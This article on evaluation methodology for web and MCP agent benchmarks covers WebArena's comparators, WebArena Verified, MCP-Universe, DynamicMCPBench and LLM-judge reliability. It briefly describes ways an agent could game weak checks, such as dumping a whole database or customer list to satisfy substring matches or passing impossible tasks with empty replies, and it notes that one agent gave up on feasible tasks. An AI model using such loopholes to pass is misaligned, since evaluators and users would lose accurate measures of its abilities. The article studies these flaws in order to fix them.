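The original WebArena checked answers in three ways for tasks that ask for information. Zhou and colleagues used exact matching for answers in a standard form, such as a single customer's name. They used substring matching when an answer had to include certain facts but could otherwise be worded freely. For example, an answer about the customer with a particular phone number had to include both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com". They used GPT-4 for more varied answers, so that "2h58min" and "2:58" could count as the same travel time.

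An agent that pasted the whole customer list into its answer would pass the Sean Miller test. *VisualWebArena* (2024), a follow-up with visual tasks, added a comparator that fails an answer if it contains anything from a list of wrong items. The comparator misses any wrong item that isn't on the list. *WebChoreArena* (2025) adopted the original three comparators for a set of longer and more tedious web tasks.

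Zhu and colleagues used a checklist to audit ten benchmarks, including WebArena. In their introduction, they report that faults in WebArena's string matching overstate agents' performance by 5.2%. In their detailed findings, they give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and attribute it to both the LLM judge and string matching, so the 5.2% is better read as an upper figure for the two faults together.

In one of its mistakes, the judge accepted a wrong answer about how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes, but the agent reported 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. A numeric comparison of the totals with any tolerance below ten minutes would have rejected this answer.

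The judge also accepted empty replies on impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop's website does not give, for which the reference answer was "N/A". According to Zhu and colleagues, an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of WebArena's tasks, so empty replies could account for much of the upper figure.

Even a written "N/A" is weak evidence that an agent investigated the task. In the original experiments, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible. It passed 78% of the impossible tasks but also gave up on 55% of the feasible ones, so some of its correct "N/A" answers probably came from a general tendency to give up.

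Substring tests in τ-bench can be exploited in the same way. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that outputs the entire database passes 9.6% of the retail tasks, compared with 6.0% for an agent that does nothing. The extra 3.6 percentage points come from tasks where the evaluator only searches the reply for a piece of database text.

### WebArena's false fails

WebArena's checks also reject correct work. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four setups and had people review every run the evaluator marked as failed. The reviewers changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements, giving priority to the state of the website and never relying on the agent's account alone. They found 9 to 14 more successes in each setup, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49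 percentage points. Strict formatting rules had caused the evaluator to reject some correct answers. It had also missed some successful changes to the site and failed some successful runs because it did not accept the agent's closing action.

These errors changed both the scores and the comparisons between setups. With a memory aid, the agent passed 49 tasks when it could take 15 actions and only 43 when it could take 25. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57, so almost all of the original gap came from evaluator errors.

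These findings are compatible with those of Zhu and colleagues. Gan's reviewers looked only at failed runs, so they could find false fails but not false passes, and the corrected score could only rise. Zhu and colleagues looked for ways to pass without doing the task. A benchmark that uses several comparators can easily have both false passes and false fails, since a substring test on one task may accept a list of every candidate while an exact match on the next rejects a correct answer with one extra word. The size of each problem depends on the agent, because substring tests favor agents that write long answers and exact matching penalizes those that add explanations to short answers.

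### What WebArena Verified changed

*WebArena Verified* (El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors in both directions. The team audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired evaluations that did not fit their tasks. They replaced substring matching with comparisons that account for each value's type, required answers in JSON, and added checks of the website's backend for tasks that change something. False fails fell by about 11% for the one baseline agent they evaluated. That figure does not cover false passes, and the improvement may be quite different for other agents.

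The required fields help prevent false passes. Suppose a task requires the agent to retrieve a piece of data, but the agent only opens the page that contains it. The original evaluator could pass this run because it checked only the page. The new evaluator fails it because the agent reported navigating instead of retrieving.

For impossible tasks, a specific error code replaces "N/A". ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* estimates that an agent guessing among M codes would be correct about once in M tries, which is one in five with the five codes used. The real rate is probably higher, since an agent that has found nothing will naturally choose "not found" over "permission denied". The codes can also produce false fails, because an agent that correctly recognises an impossible task but picks the wrong code gets no credit.

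The release also removes the LLM judge, which required rewriting some tasks. In one, the agent originally had to give the main criticisms of a product. It now has to give the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. Code can check the titles reliably, but the task no longer tests whether an agent can summarise criticism.

For tasks that change something, the released evaluator checks network events (the recorded requests between the browser and the website) instead of querying the database, as ServiceNow's *Evaluation* describes. This check keeps working when a page's layout changes, and developers can rescore old runs without restarting the sites. However, it counts a task as successful only if the agent sends the requests that a browser would send. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) evaluates Baya, an agent that can call a site's programming interface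 directly. Baya can create the requested forum post and still fail, because it never sends the browser request that the evaluator checks for. The study therefore used the corrected tasks with WebArena's original outcome checks.

WebArena Verified also has a smaller "Hard" subset, but sources differ on its size. The paper's abstract reports 137 tasks and an 83% reduction in cost. ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* lists 258 tasks, 210 on single sites and 48 that involve several, and the software's download page, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), also gives 258. The subset evidently grew between the paper and the release. The 83% matches the smaller version, since 137 is 17% of the full benchmark's 812 tasks. If cost rises in proportion to the number of tasks, the 258-task version saves about 68%. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, so anyone reporting a "Hard" result should give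 the number of tasks.

### Correct answers in the wrong format

A strict format makes answers easier to compare, but a correct answer in the wrong format still fails. Zhu and colleagues count this as a true failure if the task stated the format. That is reasonable when another program has to read the answer, because a program that needs a number cannot use a sentence, but less reasonable when the format matters only to the evaluator. If the task never stated the format, the benchmark is at fault. In research that Zhu and colleagues cite, unstated assumptions about answer formats lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

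ServiceNow argues that modern models rarely struggle to produce valid JSON. This is probably true of the strongest models, but benchmark designers cannot assume it if they also rank small models. Even valid JSON may have the wrong field names or a number stored as text.

Reporting format failures separately shows how much they matter. Suppose the code marks 66 of 100 answers correct and 22 wrong, and cannot read the other 12 because their format is wrong. The score is 66%, but 75% of the readable answers are correct. If all 12 unreadable answers were also correct, the agent would have solved 78% of the tasks. A reader who sees only the 66% cannot tell whether the agent needs better reasoning or clearer format instructions. MCP-Universe, for example, checks format separately from content.

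Developers can narrow the 66% to 78% range by having a person read the 12 answers. The report should still include the strict score, because changing it after seeing the answers makes overly generous corrections more likely. Gan and colleagues also recommend publishing the raw and corrected scores together.

### A working comparator with a wrong reference

No comparator can correct for a wrong reference answer. In the τ²-bench run that failed because the agent's replies lacked "1628", the agent correctly told the user that the remaining flights would cost $708. Vaghasiya and colleagues report that it gave this total before making the changes and again in its final reply.

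The search for "1628" worked as intended, but the reference included $920 for travel the user was cancelling. A typed comparator would also have failed the run, because 708 and 1,628 are different amounts in any format. An LLM judge given the same reference might well have made the same mistake.

Vaghasiya and colleagues list this case under τ²-bench's retail domain, but it concerns flights. It almost certainly belongs to the airline domain, which *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes as having 50 tasks and tools for booking and searching flights. The audit's retail sample has 112 tasks, so it cannot simply be the airline set under the wrong name. Perhaps some airline runs got into the sample, or this example is mislabeled. Readers who want to inspect the task can look for Task 7 in the airline domain.

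According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the later τ³-bench release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, some because their reference actions were wrong and others because their instructions were ambiguous. In two of the revised tasks, the correct outcome depends on the same ambiguous clause of the airline's policy. Under the new references, a workaround is allowed in one task and refused in the other, and the user's instructions in each task determine which outcome is correct. This fixes the two tasks but leaves the clause ambiguous for any future task that relies on it.

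### Keeping references correct

Some reference answers are correct at first and become wrong later. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, relies on live websites for some of its browser tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to these sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. The evaluator checked for page elements that no longer existed, which lowered one agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points.

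A benchmark can avoid most of this by storing its own copy of the data, as WebArena does, but the copy has to remain available. *Web$hell* (2026), a study of how agents access the web, ran only 789 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks because its team could not download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 require. For WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about real websites, the study dropped every question whose reference page was inaccessible or no longer contained the evidence, which left 420 questions. Dropping such questions is better than counting them as failures, but each team may end up with a different set.

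A second annotator is the most common safeguard against reference answers that are wrong from the start. Zhou and colleagues had two people answer each information question and brought in a third when they disagreed. This catches slips, but two people who misread a question the same way will agree on a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues report that 11.65% of the reference queries in a 500-task sample of BIRD were incorrect.

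Deriving the answer with a different method is a stronger test. If one person reads a total from the website, another can compute it with a database query. For the flight task, a developer could apply the reference cancellations to the starting database and add up the upcoming reservations that remain. This gives $708 and exposes the mistake before any agent runs.

Failed runs can also reveal wrong references. Developers should review runs where the state and calls are correct and only the text check fails, as in the "1628" case, and tasks where several different agents give the same rejected answer. The agents may all have made the same mistake, so their agreement is a reason to check the reference but not to replace it. Developers should also review a sample of passes, because a reference that is too easy to match causes no failures to investigate.

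Correcting a reference changes what a score means, so ServiceNow's result files record the task's revision number, the software version, and checksums of the evaluator's code and the task data. Two teams can compare these checksums to confirm that they used the same references. If a benchmark also keeps each agent's answers and network logs, its developers can rescore old runs after a correction without running the agents again.

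## Checking answers that change with time

The correct answers to some questions change over time. In one MCP-Universe task, the agent must find the cheapest direct flight from Singapore to Beijing five days from now. In others, it must count a software project's open bug reports, or find a restaurant or gas station rated at least 4.2. If the developers had stored the answers last month, many would probably be wrong today, and the evaluator would fail agents that reported the current values. A dynamic check avoids this by fetching or computing the reference answer when it scores the run.

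In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) measured how far live data drift by repeating the tool calls from 246 recorded runs on live MCP servers and comparing the new results with the old ones. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% gave an identical result, and nearly all the others still worked but returned something different. Only 0.4% broke because a tool had changed its format or the data had disappeared, so a developer who checks only for errors would miss almost all of the drift.

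Servers for software developers reproduced 90% of their results, while search-ranked scholarly and government sources reproduced 19% to 25%. A changed result doesn't always change a task's answer, because a search may return the same pages in a new order. More than a third of stored answers may therefore still be correct, but a developer can't tell which without checking them.

### MCP-Universe

Luo and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research built MCP-Universe around this problem. Its 231 tasks run on 11 real MCP servers with 133 tools, and cover maps, code repositories, finance, 3D design, browser automation and web search. The team wrote the tasks by hand and replaced any that a model could easily do without the servers or could solve consistently within five tries.

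Of the 84 evaluators, 4 check format, 32 are static and 48 are dynamic. A static evaluator might check how many goals a footballer scored in a past season. Dynamic evaluators fetch values such as flight prices, the weather and issue counts. For each of five models, the table shows the share of checks of each type it passed and the share of tasks it solved.

| Model | Format checks | Static checks | Dynamic checks | Tasks solved |
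|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.89% | 61.92% | 65.96% | 43.72% |
| Grok-4 | 88.03% | 49.04% | 52.98% | 33.33% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 98.29% | 61.92% | 54.74% | 29.44% |
| o3 | 73.50% | 38.63% | 43.16% | 26.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.28% | 45.21% | 30.88% | 21.65% |

Changing data did not make the checks consistently harder to pass. Nine of the 15 models in the full comparison passed a larger share of dynamic checks than of static ones, although the two types cover different tasks. These figures don't show whether the checks' verdicts are correct. Other members of the team reviewed each evaluator, but Luo and colleagues report no comparison of its verdicts with human ones.

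The results date from August 2025 and are of little use for judging current models. By November 2025, the leaderboard from Luo and colleagues also listed Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 35.06% and GPT-5, with a higher reasoning setting, at 44.16%. The abstract of their workshop paper uses the 44.16% figure, which is why two scores for GPT-5 are in circulation.

Later results are scarce. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, listed only one MCP-Universe score, DeepSeek-V3.2's 45.9%. An experimental version of that model had scored 19.91% on the official leaderboard. The difference could come from the model, the program that runs it or the live data, and the published scores are not enough to tell which.

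### Looking up a place

The MCP-Universe paper prints the code of three evaluators. One of them checks the stops on a route, for which the agent must report each place's name and its Google Maps ID. For each stop, the code:

1. searches Google Maps for the name;
2. looks through the results for a place with the reported ID, and fails the answer if there isn't one;
3. reads the types that Google gives the place, and accepts it if any of them contains a required word, such as "restaurant".

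Other code has to check the rating and the position along the route.

The code has an apparent weakness that Luo and colleagues do not discuss. The check searches by name alone, without a location. Some tasks ask for a gas station, and thousands of gas stations share the name of an oil company. If the search returns only some of them, it may miss the correct one, and the evaluator would then reject a correct answer. Looking up the ID directly would avoid this. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which presents another benchmark on live MCP servers, shows an agent using a Google Maps tool that does this.

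The third step is a substring test, so it can pass wrong answers. If a task required a park, the code would accept a place with the type "parking". Requiring the whole type to match would fix this, as long as the developer lists every acceptable type.

### Recomputing an investment

In another MCP-Universe task, the agent must work out what $25,000 of Microsoft shares, bought on January 9, 2023, would have been worth at the close of trading on January 8, 2025. The paper includes the evaluator code for a similar task, in which the agent reports a purchase date and the amount earned. The code checks that the date is correct, fetches the prices, recomputes the gain and accepts the agent's figure if it is within $0.50 of the result.

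Although both dates are in the past, the answer depends on how the calculation treats dividends, the payments a company makes to its shareholders. An unadjusted price is the price at which the share traded. A dividend-adjusted price is that price lowered to account for dividends paid since, so that the calculated return includes them.

Suppose, with invented prices, that a share costs $200 at the start and $300 at the end. In between, it pays one dividend of $5 when it is trading at $250. The adjustment multiplies earlier prices by 1 − 5/250 = 0.98, which reduces the starting price to $196. The gain is then

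gain = investment × (final price / starting price) − investment

An agent could defend any of three answers:

| Treatment of the dividend | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it (unadjusted prices) | 25,000 × 300/200 − 25,000 | $12,500.00 |
| Keep it as cash | 12,500 + 125 shares × $5 | $13,125.00 |
| Reinvest it (adjusted prices) | 25,000 × 300/196 − 25,000 | $13,265.31 |

If one of the agent and the evaluator uses adjusted prices and the other uses unadjusted ones, the agent's answer is off by $765.31, more than 1,500 times the permitted error. Even an agent that chooses the right method can fail, because rounding an adjusted starting price of about $196 to the nearest cent can change the gain by up to 98 cents.

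The printed code gets the prices from a separate function, and the paper does not show whether that function adjusts them. Either choice is reasonable if the task states it, for example by asking for the gain "ignoring dividends". The tolerance should then allow for normal rounding. A margin of $5 would still separate the three answers in the table.

The evaluator also cannot convert a reported gain to a number if the gain contains a comma or dollar sign, so it accepts "12500" but rejects "12,500".

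### Faults that come with live data

A value can change between the agent's answer and the check. If changes come at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one change in t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

A flight price that changes four times a day on average has about an 8% chance of having changed if the check runs half an hour after the agent saw it, and an 86% chance if the check runs after 12 hours. Real prices do not change this regularly, but the calculation shows why it is a bad idea to collect answers all day and score them overnight.

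The same problem affects tasks that require an action. In one MCP-Universe task, the agent must copy whichever of two code repositories has fewer open issues. If the counts are close, the correct choice can change after the agent has made the copy.

A developer can reduce this risk by fetching the reference value just before and just after the run. If the value is the same both times, the evaluator can probably use it safely. If it differs, the evaluator can accept an answer that matches either value and send any other answer to a person, since the value may have changed more than once.

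Server outages can also cause false fails. For example, MCP-Universe's check for branches in a code repository treats a server error as if the branches did not exist, the same mistake that Wei and colleagues found in their darktable validator. Failed calls are common enough to matter. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated their recorded runs, 938 calls completed and 320 failed for reasons they could not identify. An evaluator should retry a failed call and, if it still gets no data, mark the run as unscored. The benchmark should report how many runs it left out.

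Another weakness is that the agent and the evaluator often use the same source. MCP-Universe's place check calls the same Google Maps server as the agent. If Google wrongly lists a bar as a café, the agent may suggest it and the evaluator will accept it. This doesn't matter if the task is to report what a particular website shows. If the task is about the world, the developer should compare a sample of reference answers with a second source. Otherwise, an agent that gets a more accurate value elsewhere may be marked wrong.

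Finally, nobody can fully rescore an old run once the reference data is gone. A developer who finds a bug in a live check can fix it for future runs, but can no longer fetch yesterday's flight prices to rescore yesterday's run. Saving the data that the evaluator fetched, with the time and the code version, solves most of this problem. Developers can then correct the comparison rule and rescore old runs, but they can't recover the right data if the evaluator's search fetched the wrong data.

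Dynamic evaluators keep the reference answers up to date, but the tasks may still get easier or harder as the data changes. For example, counting 4 bug reports is easier than counting 400 spread over several pages. An agent's results may therefore change over time, although Luo and colleagues argue that dynamic evaluators keep them stable. Anyone comparing two agents on live data should run them on the same tasks at about the same time.

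### Keeping the data fixed

Developers can avoid many of these problems by stopping the data from changing, for example by hosting copies of websites, as WebArena does. However, these copies are simpler than live sites. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) notes that mock websites have a narrow range of controls and that saved copies of real sites severely limit where an agent can go. Live sites have complicated date pickers, pop-ups and pages that keep loading as the user scrolls, so an agent that does well on sites without these features may struggle on the real web.

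Benchmark designers can also use live tools but ask only about the past. Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI models, does this in its MCP-Atlas benchmark. In a typical task, the agent compares the share prices at which Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google first went public. These prices don't change, so a static check is enough.

However, a model may remember such facts from its training and answer without using any tools. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the tasks in WebVoyager, an older benchmark of live websites, have answers that are well-known facts or easy to find with one search. Questions about the past also don't test whether an agent can find current information, which is often why people use one. Even a past value can depend on an unstated convention, as in the investment example.

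A third method is to save the tools' responses and replay them, which is useful when the tools are no longer available. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which 55.6% of the web services in ToolBench, the collection behind *ToolLLM*, were no longer available. StableToolBench, a later version of ToolBench, put a virtual server in front of the tools to store their responses.

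DynamicMCPBench records every call and response while an agent completes a task on the live servers. A language model then turns this record into a list of required effects, such as calling a suitable tool or obtaining a particular value. Later agents get the recorded responses instead of live data, so they all see the same data whenever they run. Code then checks whether they produce the required effects.

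The drawback is that an agent can use only the responses recorded in the first run. A call with no close match in the recording returns an error, so an agent that looks for the answer through a different but equally good server can fail.

Human reviewers found many such disagreements when they examined all 750 results of one model. They agreed with about 95% of the passes but only 74% of the verdicts overall. Since the model had passed 48.5% of the tasks, these figures imply that the reviewers would have accepted nearly half of the runs the code failed. Replay may explain some of these disagreements, but the list of acceptable tools may also have been incomplete, and some tasks needed files or database tables that no longer existed.

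DynamicMCPBench also never checks the agent's final answer. An agent that fetches the correct price and then tells the user a different one can pass, although the high agreement on passes suggests that this was rare. Kamiński and colleagues had a good reason to omit this check, since people judged the stored reference answer fully correct in only 79% of cases.

### Running a reference agent at the same time

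LiveMCP-101 uses live data and produces a new reference for every run. Each of its 101 tasks comes with a plan that specifies the tool calls and the code for extracting the answer from their results. A reference agent, GPT-4.1, follows the plan. At the same time, the agent under evaluation works from the task alone and can use any method. An LLM judge compares the two results and scores the evaluated agent from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as success.

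One simple task is to find the five most recent unresolved issues in the repository of Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software on many computers. The plan is to search for open issues, sort them by date and write the first five to a file. Both agents should find the same five unless someone opens or closes an issue between their searches.

This makes the time gap much smaller but doesn't remove it. An agent can take up to 30 rounds, so it may read a value several minutes after the reference agent did. In another task, the agent has to find the view counts of YouTube videos, which can change in seconds. The judge has to allow small differences in such numbers.

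The method also depends on the plans being correct. Yin and colleagues spent about 120 hours of expert time revising them and checked each task in at least three runs. Even so, one of the three plans they print does not match its task. The task is to find the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools", but the search query in the plan is "AI art generator tutorial". If the reference agent follows the plan as printed, it will probably find different videos, and the judge may fail an agent that did what the user asked.

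A second printed plan seems incomplete. The task is to find all available Airbnb listings that meet certain conditions, but the plan makes only one search and does not request further pages of results. An agent that looks at every page could produce a more complete list than the reference. Yin and colleagues do not discuss either discrepancy. These discrepancies may be limited to the printed examples, but they show that a reference can be up to date and still fail to match the task.

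The human check of the judge may not catch such errors. Experts scored a sample of 30 tasks for each of six models and agreed closely with the judge. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large differences in scores as worse than small ones, was above 0.85 for the final results. But the experts followed the same instructions as the judge, so they may have repeated any mistake in the reference.

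### Can a judge check live data?

In August 2025, Luo and colleagues cited changing data as a reason to reject LLM judges, whose knowledge is static. But that same month, Mo and colleagues chose an LLM judge for LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 everyday tasks, because stored answers would go out of date as the data changed and because they wanted to accept different ways of solving a task.

The two arguments rest on different assumptions about what the judge sees. Suppose an agent reports that the cheapest flight costs $310. A judge that gets only the question and the answer has no current prices, so it can do little more than guess whether the price is right. Luo and colleagues' objection is correct in this case.

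LiveMCPBench's judge also gets the trajectory. If that includes the tool's response, the judge can check the agent's answer against the $310 the booking site returned a few minutes earlier, and doesn't need today's prices. It can also check whether the agent searched for the right date. This makes the objection about static knowledge much weaker.

But the trajectory contains only what the agent looked at. If a $280 flight was on a second page that the agent never opened, the judge probably can't detect it. A dynamic check that runs its own search could find the cheaper flight, although the price might have changed by then.

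A judge can also fail to use the evidence it has. Mo and colleagues attributed 45% of their judge's disagreements with people to cases where the agent wrongly assumed that it had finished or had access to information, and the judge accepted this assumption. Luo and colleagues' concern about hallucination therefore applies even when the judge has the full record.

Neither benchmark's argument is enough to decide between code and a judge. Changing data require current evidence, which both kinds of evaluator can use. LiveMCP-101 gives a judge a new reference, while DynamicMCPBench uses code to read the agent's record. Accepting several solution paths doesn't require a judge either, since checks on the final answer or state already allow them.

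The better arguments for LiveMCPBench's approach are that it needs less custom code and that some everyday requests, such as a summary of today's news, would be hard to check with code. For a single price or count, having code fetch the value and compare it with the agent's answer seems more reliable, because the check does not depend on the agent having looked in the right place.

### Making live web tasks comparable

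Scores aren't comparable if teams run different versions of the tasks, even with a perfect evaluator. This happened with WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. More than 75 of the tasks contained fixed dates that have since passed, such as a hotel stay in January 2024. One team moved the dates forward by eight months, while many others did not explain what they did. The choice of dates affects the difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach them.

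Teams also removed or changed other tasks. The developers of Browser Use, a tool that lets models control a browser, left out 55 tasks as "impossible", but Akkil and colleagues found that many were just difficult. Another company, Skyvern, changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

Emergence WebVoyager is a revised set of 535 tasks with rules to prevent this. Its main changes are:

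- **Dates.** Tasks use templates, such as a hotel stay from 20 to 24 days from now, and a script fills in the actual dates before the run.
- **Times.** A task that asked for locksmiths "open now" asks instead for those open at 10:00 a.m.
- **Websites.** Each task names the site that the agent must use, and an answer from another site counts as a failure.
- **Location.** Akkil and colleagues recommend running agents from a US internet address, because many sites show different content in different countries.
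- **Retries.** A team can repeat a run after an outage, a rate limit or a CAPTCHA (a test that blocks automated visitors), and a person may solve the CAPTCHA. Mistakes and software bugs in the agent itself count as failures.

Relative dates still leave some variation. A date 20 days from now may be an ordinary Tuesday or New Year's Eve, when hotels are full. A template that also fixes the day of the week would help, as would running all agents within the same few days.

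These rules standardise the question but do not provide the answer, so Akkil and colleagues have people judge each run using written criteria for the task. Their reviewers agreed 95.9% of the time. The researchers advise against relying on automatic evaluators for WebVoyager for now, citing research in which such evaluators disagreed with people on 20% to 40% of runs.

Under the new rules, OpenAI's web agent Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported on the original benchmark. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website. The two overall scores come from different sets of tasks, because Akkil and colleagues replaced easy tasks with harder ones and OpenAI removed an unknown number of tasks from its own test. The lower score therefore does not prove that OpenAI's figure was inflated.

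## Setting up an LLM judge

An LLM judge can assess only what its developer puts in the prompt or lets it look up. To set one up, the developer chooses the evidence, writes the criteria, and decides whether to include a reference answer. The developer also decides which model to use, how many votes to collect, whether to ask for one overall verdict or one per criterion, and whether the judge may call tools.

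### Evidence and references

In the airline example, the agent should get the customer's consent, cancel the booking and issue a $362 refund. Each kind of evidence lets a judge check a different part of this task.

| Evidence | What the judge can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether the agent reported a $362 refund | Whether the refund exists |
| Trajectory | Whether the customer agreed first, and what the cancellation tool returned | A tool that reports a refund without recording it |
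| Screenshots | What the booking page displayed | Anything outside the visible part of the page |
| Final state | Whether the database holds the cancellation and the refund | Whether the customer agreed first |

Giving the judge both the trajectory and the final state covers the whole task. It also lengthens the prompt, and judges seem to make more mistakes on long records.

A reference answer supplies facts that the judge may not know. *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues) gives its judge only the user's request, a reference answer and the agent's final answer. The judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 55 of 60 answers, all written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, the reference answers to time-sensitive questions date from the day of annotation, so they can become outdated.

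### LiveMCPBench: one verdict on the whole run

LiveMCPBench has no reference answers. Its judge works from key points, which are steps or conditions that a successful run must meet:

1. Before any agent runs, a person completes the task with the available tools and writes down the key points. A second person checks them.
2. After a run, the judge receives the task, the key points, the agent's final response, the history of tool calls and the tools' descriptions.
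3. Its instructions tell it to fail the run if the agent took information from memory instead of from a tool. They add that some tasks require the agent to create a file.
4. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, writes out its reasoning and then gives a single verdict of success or failure.

Mo and colleagues report that this judge agreed with people on 81.05% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs, or 77 of 95. When they included Claude Opus 4's runs, agreement was 78.95%. They also give the judge's pass rate and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For Claude Sonnet 4, these figures together imply the following counts:

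| | People: success | People: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 62 | 13 |
| Judge: failure | 5 | 15 |

The judge passed 93% of the successful runs but rejected only 54% of the failed ones. A judge that passed every run would have agreed with people 71% of the time, so this judge's 81% agreement is a modest improvement.

Mo and colleagues also had language models write the key points, and most of the judge models they tried agreed with people more often when using these generated lists. One example suggests a possible reason. The task was to write a PDF report, with a word cloud, on current trends in the WeChat Reading app. One list of key points repeats what the user asked for, such as the file name and the word cloud. The other, apparently written by a person, includes creating a Word document and converting it to PDF, which the user never requested. A judge that applied this second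 list literally would fail an agent that produced the PDF directly. Criteria should therefore describe the required result and leave out the steps their author happened to take.

### MCP-Atlas: one verdict per claim

Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, break the reference answer into separate factual claims, 4.7 per task on average. For each claim, the judge receives only the claim and the agent's final answer. It scores the claim 1 if the answer fully covers it, 0.5 if the answer covers part of it, and 0 otherwise. The task's coverage is the average:

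coverage = (sum of claim scores) / (number of claims)

The agent passes if coverage is at least 0.75. It can use any sequence of tools, because the judge never sees the trajectory.

In one task, the user wants the abstract of a paper on advertising controls, and the start date and locality of their own most engaging ad campaign. There are five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the fact that three campaigns tie at a 15% engagement rate, their start dates and their localities. An agent that gets everything right except the dates has a coverage of 4/5, or 0.8, and passes even though the user asked for a date. The method also doesn't penalize false statements that no claim covers.

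The cutoff strongly affects the results. GPT-5.5 passes 90.2% of tasks with a cutoff of 0.5, 75.3% with 0.75 and 56.4% with 0.9. The judge's instructions are also lenient about numbers, generally allowing values within 5% of the reference. A judge that applied this literally would accept $1,190 for an order that cost $1,250, although the instructions also ask it to consider how much precision the subject needs.

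### Mind2Web 2: a tree of checks

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) evaluates agents that search the web and write answers with sources. Its 130 tasks often have many acceptable answers, and the facts may change from day to day, so each task has its own judging program with a tree-shaped rubric. *AgentSearchBench* has an almost identical abstract, also with 130 tasks, and appears to be the same benchmark under another title.

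The program works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts details from the answer, such as product names, prices and links.
2. A language model makes a series of yes-or-no checks. Some test the answer against the task, such as whether a price is within the budget. Others compare a statement with the text and a screenshot of the web page that the answer cites.
3. Code combines the results, starting with the individual checks at the ends of the branches and finishing with a score for the whole task.

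Some checks are critical, meaning that failing one gives the branch above it a score of zero. If all the critical checks pass, the branch gets the average score of its non-critical parts, or 1 if it has none. Suppose a user wants five pieces of furniture within a fixed budget. The budget is critical, and each piece is a non-critical branch with its own requirements. An answer with four suitable pieces scores 0.8 if the total is within the budget and 0 if it is not. MCP-Atlas could likewise make the campaign dates critical.

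The tree can also make later checks depend on earlier ones. If the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, the program skips the email check when the paper is wrong.

The trees have 50 nodes on average, and the largest has 603. A language model drafts each program, and people then revise it in two rounds. To test the judges, a person repeated 720 of their checks and disagreed with 35. A developer of the judges reviewed these 35 cases with that person, and they concluded that the person had been wrong in 27. The team counted seven of the other eight as errors by the judge, which gives 99.03% accuracy.

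This figure applies to single checks, and a task has 34 of them on average. If errors were independent, about 28% of answers would have at least one wrong check, though many of these errors would not change whether the answer passes. The review also covered only disagreements between the person and the judge, so it missed any mistakes they shared.

### How reliably models check single criteria

Studies such as AgentRewardBench compare judges with people on whole runs. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can tell if an output meets one criterion, a smaller step that rubrics depend on. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 1,615 items on research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and 843 on the trajectories of coding agents, averaging 49,400 tokens, for a total of 2,458 items.

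Two groups of people labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and specificity and is 50% for guessing. Peng and colleagues calculate it for each of four types of criterion and then take the mean.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
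|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human groups (average) | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models did about as well as the human groups, though the humans' scores may be slightly too high because their own labels helped determine the correct labels. Newer models may well do better. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was about 7 points behind the best judge on research reports but 18 behind on coding trajectories, so a small judge that works on final answers may not be good enough for long trajectories.

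Models with similar scores made different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two models' errors overlapped on average by only 16% for research reports and 21% for coding. GPT-5.4 tended to be too lenient on research reports and too strict on coding, for example by treating optional conditions as requirements. A developer should therefore test a judge on the kind of run it will score.

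Peng and colleagues also tried different ways of using six of the models, on a fifth of the items:

- **Prompt wording.** They added an instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence. On coding items, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. An instruction to accept equivalent wording lowered five of the six scores on coding. Neither instruction had a consistent effect on research reports.
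- **Batching.** Putting several criteria in one prompt saves money, because the model reads the output only once. On coding items, all six models got worse with four or five criteria per prompt, and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points with five. The effects on research reports were smaller and mixed, ranging from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3.
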